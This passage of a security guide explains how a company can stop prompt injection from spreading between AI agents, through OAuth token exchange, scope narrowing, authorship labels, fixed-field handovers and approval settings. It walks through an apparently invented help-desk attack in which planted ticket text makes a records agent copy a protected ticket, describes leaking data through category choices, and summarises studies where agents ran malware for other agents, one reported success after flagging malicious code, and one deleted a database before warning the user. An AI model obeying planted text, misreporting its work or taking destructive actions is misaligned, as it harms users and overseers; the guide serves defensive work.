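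A company can avoid this by issuing a new, narrower token at each handover. A published standard covers the new token, but narrowing it is mostly up to the company.

### How one token becomes another

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for giving an application limited access to a service on a user's behalf. The application gets a token instead of the user's password. The token is a piece of data, usually signed, that sets out what its holder may do and for how long. An authorization server, often part of the company's sign-in system, issues the tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) added a way for a service to trade a token it has received for a new one.

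Suppose the triage agent and the records agent run as separate services, and an administrator asks the triage agent to categorise a ticket. The exchange then works like this:

1. The administrator signs in, and the authorization server gives the triage agent a token. Its subject, the person on whose behalf the work happens, is the administrator. Its actor is the triage agent.
2. The triage agent calls the records agent and sends the token with the request.
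3. The records agent sends that token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`. It adds a token of its own, the `actor_token`, to show which agent will now act. It also specifies the service it wants to call, here the ticket system, and the operations it wants to perform there, known as scopes.
4. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a new token for the ticket system. In one of the standard's examples the new token lasts 60 seconds.

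The actor token is optional. If the records agent leaves it out, the new token identifies only the administrator, and the ticket system can't detect that an agent made the call. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. With an actor token, the server can issue a token that names both the user and the agent, which is on-behalf-of authorization, but the server's policy decides whether to include the agent's name. A product can support token exchange and still issue tokens that name only the user, so an auditor should decode a real token and check that it names the agent.

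A token can also restrict which agent may continue the task. Its `may_act` claim (a claim is a field in a token) identifies a party that may act for the subject. If the triage agent's token named the records agent in that claim, the server could refuse an exchange requested by any other agent the orchestrator had discovered. This check is optional too.

### A token for two agents

When the records agent calls the ticket system, its token could contain these claims:

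```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "exp": 1791331260,
  "sub": "administrator@example.com",
  "scope": "tickets.read tickets.update",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "triage-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, `aud` the service that should accept it, and `exp` the time it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The top-level `sub` claim identifies the administrator. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and each earlier actor is nested one level deeper, so this token shows that the triage agent passed the task to the records agent.

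Under the standard, the ticket system may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". The ticket system can therefore refuse an update because the records agent isn't allowed to make it, but not because the triage agent, which reads strangers' text, is listed as an earlier actor.

A company that wants such a rule has to apply it earlier, when the records agent requests its token. The triage agent is still the current actor in the token the records agent submits, so the authorization server can take that into account. If the records agent later passes the task to the accounts agent, the triage agent becomes an earlier actor. Any restriction that later services must respect therefore has to go into the top-level claims at the first handover, and `scope` is the claim meant for that.

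The invented company's refund rule can also use the actor claim to detect an agent and refuse any request whose token names an actor.

### Why a correct token lets the attack through

Suppose the records agent presents the token above to copy the protected ticket into Costello's INC0000002, the ticket with the planted text in its description. The ticket system's checks all pass. The signature is valid, the token hasn't expired and the audience is right. The administrator may update tickets, the records agent may act for the administrator, and `tickets.update` covers the description. Every claim in the token is also true, because the administrator did start the task.

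But the token doesn't record that the administrator asked only for a category, and it has no claim identifying who wrote the sentence that prompted the update.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar loss with email. A user allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then issues a credential that allows sending any email. The mail service can validate that credential and still deliver a message to Bob, because it never received the limits on recipient and content.

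The company can write the administrator's intended limit into the token. Who wrote the text is a separate problem, which depends on what one agent will accept from another.

### Cutting authority at each handover

Scope attenuation means cutting the authority handed on at each delegation so that it can shrink but never grow. As a formula:

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *T*ᵢ

Here *A*₀ is everything the user may do, *T*ᵢ is what agent *i*'s task allows, and ∩ keeps only what appears in both. For a chain of *n* agents, this gives *A*ₙ = *A*₀ ∩ *T*₁ ∩ … ∩ *T*ₙ, so no later agent can regain an operation that an earlier task left out.

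The token exchange standard allows a service to ask for a narrower scope, and it suggests limited scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse. However, it does not require the server to keep the new scope within the old one.

Applied to the ServiceNow ticket, the formula gives:

- *A*₀, the administrator's authority: read every ticket, change any field, assign roles, send email and much else.
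- *T*₁, the triage task: read tickets and set a ticket's category.
- *A*₁ = *A*₀ ∩ *T*₁: read tickets and set a category.
- *T*₂, the Record Management agent's task: read, create and update any record in a table that descends from the task table.
- *A*₂ = *A*₁ ∩ *T*₂: read tickets and set a category.

The recruited agent can still save a category, which is its job here. It can no longer overwrite the description of INC0000002, so the copy fails. Attempts to assign a role or send an email fail for the same reason. But the agent can still read INC0000001, because the triage task allows reading tickets.

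The company has to write *T*₁ from the task, not from the triage agent's tools. The triage agent needs help because it has no tool for setting a category. If its limit matched its tools, *A*₁ would allow only reading, and the records agent couldn't save the category either. The triage agent has to hold a permission it cannot use itself, so a script that generates limits from tool lists will break legitimate handovers.

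A tighter limit could cover only the ticket the administrator asked about. The table lists what the recruited agent could still do with the administrator's authority under each version, assuming it had the tools.

| Limit on the triage task | Overwrite a description | Assign a role | Read INC0000001 | Set a wrong category on INC0000002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read any ticket, set any category | No | No | Yes | Yes |
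| Read and categorise INC0000002 only | No | No | No | Yes |

The version in the bottom row would have kept the protected ticket out of reach. It suits a request about one ticket, but not an agent that compares a new ticket with older ones to choose a category, or an administrator who asks for the whole day's queue to be sorted, since INC0000001 might be in that queue.

### What attenuation leaves open

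Blocking writes to the description doesn't fully prevent leaks while the agent can still read the protected ticket. Suppose the category menu has eight options. The planted text could tell the agent to choose "Network" if INC0000001 mentions redundancies and "Printer" if it doesn't, and the attacker could then read the answer from the category on his own ticket. Each ticket can reveal one of eight answers, or three bits, which is far too slow for copying a document but enough to answer a question about one.

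The formula also gives less protection when the task is broad. If the administrator asks the assistant to tidy up the ticket queue, editing descriptions is part of the task, so the formula allows the copy. The formula doesn't limit an agent that runs under its own account, because that agent's authority comes from the account's roles rather than from *A*ᵢ₋₁.

Intersecting permissions doesn't limit the total across several agents either. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the task to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record, so that once one agent reserves the purchase, the other can't. A retry after a timeout can also cause a double purchase, since the first attempt may have gone through.

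Delegation can also branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues point out. A records agent that serves the help desk and the finance team at the same time has to keep their permissions separate. If it pools them, it is vulnerable to the same confusion as Hardy's compiler.

### Proposals for setting and enforcing the limits

Someone has to decide what each task allows, and software has to enforce that decision. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 address both needs.

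*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is an October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. South found existing OAuth methods adequate for agents that work within one trust domain, such as a company's own tools, while the user waits. These methods may fall short when agents cross company boundaries, run unattended or serve several people at once. South calls for on-behalf-of authorization in place of impersonation, and warns that agents that recruit other agents create complex chains with no clear mechanism for narrowing scope. The paper reports no test results, but the finding on single-domain use is encouraging for a company whose agents all use one sign-in system.

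#### Signed tokens and an intent check

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a token for each handover that lists the sender, the receiver, the permitted actions, the purpose, the policy rules that apply and an expiry time. Each token also contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so an investigator can trace a task back to the person who started it. Altering any token breaks this chain of hashes.

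Ordinary software signs the tokens, and it won't sign one that lets the receiver take an action the sender can't. Planted text can't change this rule because the software contains no language model. A proxy then blocks any API call that isn't on the list derived from the token. With the triage limit in place, the proxy would block the description update.

Patil adds an intent check to catch what the sample token missed. A small language model judges whether the new subtask contradicts the original request. On a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the full system caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Alone, the intent check caught only 1.7% of malicious subtasks with an off-the-shelf model, and 88.3% after the model was trained on 190 examples. When Patil reworded attacks more carefully, 20 out of 23 got past it.

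A planted ticket would use careful rewording. Costello's text presented the copying as a step before the original task, and a model looking for contradictions might well find none, so the fixed limits are the part of the design worth copying. Patil also ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, and found no violation of the six fixed properties across about 2.7 million states. That supports the logic of the design, but not any particular product built on it.

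#### Forbidden combinations

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) computes the intersection outside the model at each handover, separately for resources, types of action and classes of data. It adds a list of forbidden combinations of actions, which can only grow as the task moves down the chain. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send external email, but once it has read a confidential document in a session, the system blocks it from sending the email. Budgets limit quantities such as the numbers of handovers and irreversible actions.

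Muruaga tested these limits by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into each run of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, so that the results didn't depend on how well a model resists. The limits cut the success rate of attacks that sent data out from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered records or settings.

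On InjecAgent, another public benchmark, all 544 data-stealing attacks failed when the list of blocked combinations was complete, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through. Blocking combinations does not stop an attack that needs only one permitted action, and 60.4% of the benchmark's direct-harm attacks still worked.

The protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed. Across 949 pairings of a legitimate task with an attack, that share fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions.

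Muruaga's evidence is weaker for chains than for combinations. The only tests with several handovers were 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight handovers each, and all came out as expected. The security results come from synthetic tasks and attacks that Muruaga designed or inserted, so benchmarks run by others would be more convincing.

In the copied-ticket case, the system would need to forbid reading a restricted record and then writing to one that more people can open. It would have to treat these as separate types of action from ordinary reads and updates. If its only types were "read ticket" and "update ticket", forbidding the pair would also stop the agent from saving a category after reading a ticket. In the domains Muruaga tested, three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences were enough. A security team could write and review that many by hand.

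The history of actions covers only one session, so an attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another passes the check. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation. It matters especially for second-order attacks, which rely on storing text between sessions. In the invented company, the triage agent could copy a protected detail into a ticket summary during the day, and the reporting agent could email it to managers in its own scheduled session.

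#### Checking relationships when the agent acts

One drawback of tokens is that their contents are fixed once the server issues them. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a framework that instead keeps delegations in a central graph and checks it when an agent acts. The framework builds on OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine that works out permissions from relationships, such as someone owning a document. It adds relationships for agents, such as a user delegating to an agent under a condition like "only inside the company network" and for a limited range of resources.

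They add these relationships on top of a company's existing access rules without changing those rules. Both the relationships and the rules must allow a request, so the agent can't open a document that its user can't. In the ticket case, the engine would look for an unbroken chain of delegations from the administrator to the records agent that covered the description of INC0000002, but it would find one only for the category.

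Ibrahim and Li support the framework with formal proofs and with measurements of its overhead on large synthetic models. A company using it would still have to enter the right delegations. If the graph showed that the administrator had delegated all tickets to the triage agent, the framework would allow the copy.

### Where longer chains still fall short

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines how much of this an ordinary development team already has. It assumes that an attacker fully controls an agent's model and derives eight requirements. Every handover should trace back to authority that a person granted, and should only narrow that authority. Credentials should work only for the agent that holds them, expire soon, and depend on keys that change regularly. Revoking a credential should take effect promptly, the audit log should reveal tampering, and software outside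 the model should make every access decision.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. The researchers ran an attack scenario against LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. None of the toolkits claims to be an authorization system, so these gaps are work left to developers, not defects. MCP did better because its specification uses OAuth, and tokens for one server don't work on another. But it doesn't narrow authority at each handover or record delegation between agents.

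The researchers also compared the eight requirements with nine existing standards and token designs and found that none covered all eight. By their reading, token exchange records the delegation chain and supports short-lived tokens, but only partly supports narrowing authority. Two token designs, macaroons and Biscuit, do support it, because any holder can add a restriction and nobody can remove one. Other standards bind a token to its holder so that a thief can't use it. No standard profile combines these mechanisms for agents that delegate to other agents.

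Their own combination is a small broker that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. In 2,000 randomised scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 with a broad credential. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so the delay is no reason to avoid such checks.

The figure of 1.5 reflects how small the assigned tasks were, so it is evidence that the broker enforces its limits, but not that a help desk could define its tasks that tightly. The researchers had not yet connected the broker to any of the toolkits or tested it with a live model. Both work for VotalAI, and the paper presents the company's commercial product as applying the same principles. The broker blocks the confused deputy, which the paper lists among the threats it stops, only when the misuse falls outside the delegated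 task. If the task included updating tickets, the broker would let the copy through.

In their survey, Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single handover well but doesn't support chains of several, and that no deployed standard lets a service verify such a chain. They also note that nothing maps OAuth scopes to what an agent can do. A scope like `tickets.update` was designed for an application whose code determines which field it will change. The main unresolved gaps, according to a survey by Surapani and colleagues, are checking each action as it happens and limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions.

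Two IETF drafts address part of the problem. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate a delegation path over successive token exchanges. They differ, among other things, in how much of the path they disclose. In April, Prasad and colleagues said they wrote the draft because earlier actors in a standard token are only informational. Their June version expires on 17 December 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors in several kinds of token and to mark each actor's entity type. That draft expires on 1 November 2026.

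Drafts can change or lapse, so a company shouldn't build on either yet. If they succeed, an investigator could trust the recorded path more, and services from different vendors could read it the same way. Neither draft would stop Costello's attack, in which the path was genuine.

### What a company can use now

The table sets out how far each mechanism has got by October 2026 and what it would do to the copied ticket.

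| Mechanism | Availability | Effect on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange with an actor claim | Published standard since 2020 | Identifies both agents, but lets the copy through |
| Narrower scope at each exchange | Possible where the company controls the authorization server's policy | Stops the write, if setting a category has its own scope |
| Macaroons or Biscuit tokens | Published designs, but each service has to accept them | Same as a narrower scope |
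| Relationship checks for agents | OpenFGA is available; the additions for agents are research | Stops the write, if the delegations are drawn narrowly |
| Forbidden combinations | Research code, publicly available | Stops the write, if the right pair is on the list |
| Intent check by a model | Research prototype | Unreliable against careful wording |
| Verifiable actor chains | IETF drafts | Better evidence afterwards |

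Most companies that run their own sign-in system can implement the measures in the first two rows, provided that each agent has its own identity. However, Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and an actor claim can't distinguish between agents that share a key. Within a single platform such as ServiceNow, role masks are the closest equivalent, but they restrict access by whole role, not by individual field or ticket.

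For the invented company, the most useful change would be a new scope, `tickets.set_category`. The authorization server would grant the records agent only this scope and `tickets.read` whenever the incoming token's current actor is the triage agent. The ticket system would have to enforce the new scope's limit, because the scope restricts nothing if the system treats it as permission to update everything.

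Each token exchange request should also cover only one service. If an agent requests two scopes at two services, the token grants both scopes at both services, four combinations where the task may need only two. The server should require the agent to authenticate when it requests an exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

An auditor can then test the narrowing directly, starting from a token that permits only reading and setting a category:

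1. As the records agent, request an exchange with `tickets.update`. The server should refuse, or return a token with less.
2. Check the scope in the reply. The standard requires the server to state it if it differs from the one requested.
3. Use the new token to change a description. The ticket system should refuse.
4. Revoke the original token and try the new one again.

The new token may well still work at the last step, because the standard creates no lasting link between it and the original token and leaves revocation to each implementation. If it does, the company's only protection is a short token lifetime. If the token lasts 60 seconds, as in the standard's example, a recruited agent soon has to request another, and the server can refuse. If it lasts several hours, the agent keeps its authority long after someone has noticed the attack and cut off the first agent.

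## Decide what an agent may accept from another agent

A narrow token limits what the records agent can do, but within those limits the agent still carries out whatever task another agent sends. In Costello's test, the Record Management agent carried out a task that came from a stranger's ticket. Experiments since 2024 favour controlling what reaches the receiving agent over trying to make that agent more suspicious.

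### Why the second agent obeys

Vendors train models to rank text by its role in the conversation. The product's standing instructions (the system message) rank highest, followed by the user's messages. Tool output, such as the text of a ticket, ranks lowest, and the model should treat it only as information. This training is one reason recent models often ignore instructions they find in a ticket. But the harness, the software around the model, assigns the roles, and the model cannot independently check who wrote a passage.

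He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, traced what happens to these roles when one agent delegates to another:

1. The first agent reads a file, and the harness adds the contents to the conversation as tool output.
2. The agent decides to delegate, and writes a task for a second agent that repeats an instruction from the file.
3. The harness opens a new conversation for the second agent and enters the task as a user message.
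4. The second agent follows the task as a request from its user.

Here the harness gives the text more authority as part of its normal work, without the attacker forging anything. The new conversation has no record that the text came from a file.

One of their examples used GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A file contained a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. When the first agent handled the request itself, it inspected the server's code and refused. When the request was delegated to a second agent running the same model, that agent started the server.

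The main experiment covered six coding-agent products, each with a 2026 model, and 13 harmful goals such as stealing credentials or deleting a database. As a baseline, He and colleagues tried three known injection methods that left the hostile text as tool output, with up to ten attempts each. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted all three methods on all 13 goals. Gemini CLI did worst, with the most effective method reaching seven goals. The delegation attack reached all 13 goals on all six products. Once the harness relabelled the text, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average.

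The success rate over all attempts ranged from 31.7% for Claude Code to 100% for Codex, because the first agent did not always delegate. Automatic permission reviewers, which infer what the user has authorised from the same roles, also failed to prevent the attacks.

Besides delegation, text can gain rank through persistent goals and scheduled tasks, which store it and later return it to an agent as a user message. Attacks through the four such routes that the researchers tested reached all 13 goals. An agent that can write another agent's standing instructions can give text the highest rank, so a company should deny that ability to any agent that reads text from outsiders.

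The experiment changed two things at once, so the cause is less certain. The second agent received a request with a higher rank, but it also never saw the file that prompted the request, so it had less reason to inspect anything. In one run, a Claude Code agent deleted a database and warned the user only afterwards. Giving the request its correct role might therefore restore only some of the agent's caution.

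These were also coding agents, and a help-desk platform may build its conversations differently. An auditor can check by putting a harmless marker phrase in a test ticket, triggering a handover, and seeing where the phrase appears in the second agent's recorded input.

### How researchers first measured the trust between agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, simulated chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others refined or acted on its output. The planted text included an instruction for each agent to copy that text into its own output. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, a version without this instruction had little success getting past the second agent. The self-copying version got further, though its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the whole history.

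Costello's ticket had to cross only one handover, so it did not have to copy itself. In longer chains, shortening the history that agents share is an easy precaution.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at ignoring the planted text, but when it did accept the instructions, it carried them out more accurately.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked the orchestrator's decisions. They tested three agent frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, though they ran Crew AI only with the OpenAI models. A user asked the system to open a web page whose content imitated an error report. The orchestrator tried to resolve the error and sent the attacker's code to an agent that could run it.

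Averaged across models, this worked in 45–64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator, while older injection templates worked in 0–1%. Triedman and colleagues explain the difference as a confused deputy problem, in which the reading agent passes on what it found and the rest of the system trusts the report because it came from another agent. AutoGen was vulnerable even when its agents took turns in a fixed order. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

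The most quoted number comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tried to make 18 models install malware by three routes:

| How the malicious request arrived | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|
| Directly from the user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| From another agent that had read the document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

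Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the document but ran the same malware for another agent.

The 100% does not measure how often an attack works, because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable after a single success across six prompts, each run up to three times. This generous definition does not explain the whole result, since one of the six prompts succeeded on every model through the second agent. The setup probably explains some of it, because the second agent existed only to execute what the first one sent and had minimal security instructions.

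### What newer models changed

The early studies tested models released by mid-2025, while He and colleagues tested models from 2026. Three of the six newer products resisted every baseline attack, which suggests that models have become better at treating tool output as untrusted. The studies' tasks and products differ too much to measure any improvement.

Most of the gain is in the first agent, which reads the hostile text. Every delegated attack in that setting succeeded, so Claude Code's 31.7% reflects how often the first agent could be led to delegate.

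Some newer models refuse an openly harmful order whatever its rank. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 carried out none of the 13 goals when the researchers wrote malicious code directly into its standing instructions, but it carried out all 13 when the instructions only pointed to a separate script.

This kind of resistance depends on the model recognising harm, and malware is easier to recognise than a misuse of ordinary operations. Costello's ticket contained an instruction to copy one ticket's text into another. Help-desk staff do that legitimately, so a model that refuses to run malware may still follow the instruction.

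### Keep the agent that reads apart from the agent that acts

Costello's two agents already had separate jobs, with one categorising tickets and the other updating records. This gave no protection because the stranger's words could still shape the task that reached the second agent. Separation only works if the acting agent gets its task from a source that outsiders cannot write to.

CaMeL, an earlier design for a single assistant, does this with two models. A privileged model plans the order of the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model only processes text (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*). For the VPN ticket, the plan would be to read INC0000002, choose a category and save it. Text planted in the ticket could not add a step that reads INC0000001, because the plan exists before any model opens the ticket.

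The outsider can still influence the values that the plan uses. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL with a smart lock. The homeowner asked the assistant to give his daughter access using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker had added a different ID to that message. The assistant followed the right plan but gave the wrong person access. At the invented company, the same weakness could cause a legitimate refund to go to an account number that a stranger had put in a ticket.

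Strict separation can also make an agent much less useful. The same paper tested IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own model and puts a planning model in the middle. IsolateGPT cut the attack success rate from 39.14% to 0.82% on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used. But it got only 37.32% right on a separate set of legitimate tasks that needed two tools, compared with 79.27% for an unprotected agent, and took about three times as long. The paper proposes a rival system, so the comparison may not show IsolateGPT at its best.

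IsolateGPT also failed when hostile text from a knowledge base reached the planning model. Between 43% and 55% of those attacks worked, depending on the type of harm. A help desk's orchestrator should therefore not read ticket descriptions, even if it has no tools that change records.

A fixed plan suits routine categorisation, but not a ticket that says the fault is the same as one the employee reported in March, because the agent learns that it needs the March ticket only after reading the new one. A company could use fixed plans for routine categorisation and have staff handle tickets that refer to earlier ones.

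### Pass fixed fields instead of free text

The reading agent still has to give the acting agent something. If that is a sentence, the attacker may have shaped it, and the harness may relabel it as a user's request. For the VPN ticket, three fields are enough:

```
{
  "ticket": "INC0000002",
  "action": "set_category",
  "category": "network"
}
```

Ordinary software checks the message before anything acts on it. It takes the ticket number from the administrator's request, since otherwise planted text could make the agent recategorise someone else's ticket. It accepts only permitted actions and only categories from the menu, and it rejects messages with extra fields. Saving the category then needs no language model, so no second agent is exposed to planted text.

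A follow-up test by Lupinacci and colleagues supports limiting agents to narrow inputs. They gave agents a tool that could only ping a network address, and hid a malicious command after the address. Single agents with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the whole string to the tool, and the command ran. With two agents, the second extracted only the address, and the attack failed. This relied on the model to drop the command, and software that enforces the input format would be more dependable.

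The protection disappeared when the researchers swapped ping for `find`, a Linux program that searches for files and has an option to run commands on the results. All three models carried out the attack, even with two agents. An auditor should therefore check what each field can hold as well as how many fields there are. A field for a web address, a database query or a script can contain a harmful instruction in a valid format.

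The format also needs a way to report trouble. The warnings that the coding agents put in the malicious code had no effect on the orchestrator, which received only a report of success. A status field with values such as "refused" and "suspicious content" would let the software stop the task.

Fixed fields require somebody to define a format for every kind of handover. They also conflict with agent discovery, since nobody can write a format in advance for a job nobody planned. Adding a free-text "notes" field for unusual cases would reopen the route for planted text. If a task needs prose, such as a summary or a draft reply, the prose can go to a person or to an agent without tools that could do harm.

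### Carry labels and enforce them outside the model

When agents with useful tools have to exchange prose, the platform can record where it came from. The simplest way is to label each message in the prompt. Lee and Tiwari added the sending agent's name to the start of each message to show the receiving model that it did not come from the user. This alone cut the attack success rate by only 5%.

A second technique, which inserted a special symbol to mark text from agents, stopped every attack until the researchers adapted their planted text to interfere with the symbol. After that, 76% of attacks succeeded. Using the name and the symbol together stopped every attack the researchers tried, but they had written those attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

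A sender's name is also the wrong label for this purpose because it would identify the triage agent, which sent the copying request but didn't originate it. The label has to identify whoever wrote the text that the triage agent read.

Labels are more dependable if software checks them and the model cannot override the result. FIDES, a 2025 design from Microsoft researchers, does this for a single agent by labelling data for trustworthiness and secrecy and checking the labels when the agent calls a tool. SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues propose, extends the idea to several agents:

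1. Before any agent runs, someone labels each tool, agent and knowledge base. The labels record whether a source is trusted or "unfiltered", whether a tool reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is.
2. During a task, the software draws a graph. Each tool call, result and message between agents adds an arrow.
3. Before a tool runs, the software compares the graph with a list of rules.
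4. If a rule matches, the software blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

One rule blocks any path from an unfiltered external source to a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity, no matter how many agents are in between. In Costello's test, the path would run from the tool that read INC0000002, through the two agents, to the update tool. With suitable labels, the rule would block the copy regardless of how the attacker worded the ticket.

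The evidence for SEAgent is strong for single agents but thin for handovers between agents. SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks. The only evidence on attacks between agents is a case study in which a malicious search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door and SEAgent blocks the request. Larger tests with several agents measured speed and task completion without labels or enforcement, so they cannot show how much legitimate cooperation between agents the rules would block.

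A help desk would have to choose its labels carefully. The rule applies only to sources labelled external, and whoever labels the ticket table might reasonably call it local because it sits in the company's own system. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so that label could let Costello's copy through. The inventory of fields is a better basis for the label because it records who can write to each field.

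The labels also belong to tools, so a ticket from the head of security gets the same label as one from a stranger. Text that an agent saves can lose its history altogether, as the invented company's ticket summaries do. To prevent this, the platform has to save the label with the text and pass it on:

authors(output) = the union of authors(*x*) over every text *x* that the agent read

A summary of one emailed ticket would then carry the label "anyone", even though an agent wrote it. But after a few rounds of summaries built on summaries, much of the company's data may carry that label, and a strict rule would block most of the work.

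Even in the small benchmark of legitimate tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two. In both, an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let text planted on one of its pages reach the same tools.

Zhou and Zhang note that information an agent finds can inform its decisions without granting it any authority. For example, an agent may choose a category based on a ticket about the VPN dropping every afternoon, but the ticket cannot give it permission to open another employee's ticket. Labels on sources enforce this distinction only roughly, because they block sensitive actions that the ticket merely informed as well as those that came from instructions in the ticket.

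### Limit the agent to what the author could do

A stricter rule uses the author's own permissions, and David C's advice included a loose version of it. Stated exactly, once an agent has read text by authors *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, it may do only what the task allows and what each of those authors could have done:

*B* = *A* ∩ *R*(*w*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*w*ₖ)

*A* is the authority left after scope attenuation, and *R*(*w*) is everything author *w* may do on the platform. If the agent passes the task to another agent, that agent starts with *B*, because the text it receives derives from the same authors.

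In Costello's test, the administrator asks the assistant to categorise INC0000002. The triage agent opens the ticket, and the platform looks up the ticket's author, who can read only his own tickets. The planted text contains a request for INC0000001, which the author cannot open, so the platform refuses it even though the administrator could open that ticket. The platform also refuses the recruited agent. Scope attenuation allowed this read whenever the task covered all tickets, so an attacker could also leak an answer through the choice of category.

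The table compares the two limits. It assumes that employees can edit their own tickets but only help-desk staff can set categories.

| Action after the agent reads INC0000002 | Scope attenuation: read any ticket, set any category | Author's rights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Read INC0000001, as the planted text asks | Allowed | Refused |
| Overwrite the description of INC0000002 | Refused | Allowed |
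| Assign an administrator role | Refused | Refused |
| Read a colleague's ticket about the same VPN fault | Allowed | Refused |
| Save the category "network" | Allowed | Refused |

The last two rows are the useful work that the rule blocks, and the final one is the job that the administrator asked for.

The problem is worse with batches. Suppose the administrator asks the agent to sort the day's queue, and the first two tickets come from different employees, who can each read only their own tickets. Once the agent has read the first ticket, it may open only what its author could, so the platform blocks it from opening the second. Tickets emailed from outside leave the agent with no authority at all, because the sender has no account.

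The order in which the agent reads tickets also creates a gap. Suppose a help-desk manager wrote INC0000001, and the agent opens it first with the administrator's rights. The manager can open every ticket, so the agent may then read the planted text in INC0000002. The rule would then let the agent edit that ticket's description, since both authors could, and the protected text would leak. Scope attenuation would stop this write unless the task included editing descriptions.

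Starting a new session for each ticket solves both problems. One reporter's limits no longer carry over to the next ticket, and no protected text from an earlier ticket remains in the model's input. This requires more model calls, and the agent can no longer notice that twelve people have reported the same fault. Ordinary software could detect some of these repeats by counting tickets with the same category and office.

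The company can then restore individual operations as written exceptions. Saving a category is a good candidate, because ordinary software can restrict it to the menu and to the ticket in the administrator's request. If the agent runs in a new session without access to INC0000001, it has no secret to encode in its choice, and a stranger can at worst cause a wrong category. Each exception should cover one operation with fixed fields, because a broader one such as "update ticket" would allow much of the original attack again.

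Partial defences can leave some risk even when combined. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that four architectural defences together cut the success rate of injection from 31.2% to 4.2% across 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system. If each attempt independently had a 4.2% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 tickets. The protection from the author rule does not depend on probability if the platform applies the rule in ordinary software and records authors correctly, but every exception has to be safe even when the attacker controls the model's choice.

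In the invented company, the agent can categorise tickets using fixed fields and one exception. It cannot find another employee's earlier ticket that way, because it would need to read text that the reporter may not see. An administrator could allow that read for a particular ticket if the request shows which record the agent wants and that a stranger's ticket prompted it.

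## Decide which actions need a person's approval and which are blocked

An agent working on one employee's ticket can ask an administrator for permission to read another employee's, but each request interrupts someone. A company therefore has to decide which actions justify the interruption. Most other actions can run without approval, and a few should be blocked even if a person would approve them.

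### Supervised and autonomous tools

ServiceNow administrators make this choice for each tool. ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* (2025) describes an "Execution mode" field on the form for tools that create, look up, update or delete records. A supervised tool needs input from a person while it runs, and an autonomous tool does not. Costello's attack needed autonomous tools, and in his post for AppOmni he advises supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email.

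The mode applies to everything the tool can do. If one tool can update any field of a ticket, supervised mode requires approval for setting a category as well as for overwriting a description. An administrator who wants to require approval for overwriting descriptions but not for setting categories needs an autonomous tool that can only set a category and a supervised tool for other updates.

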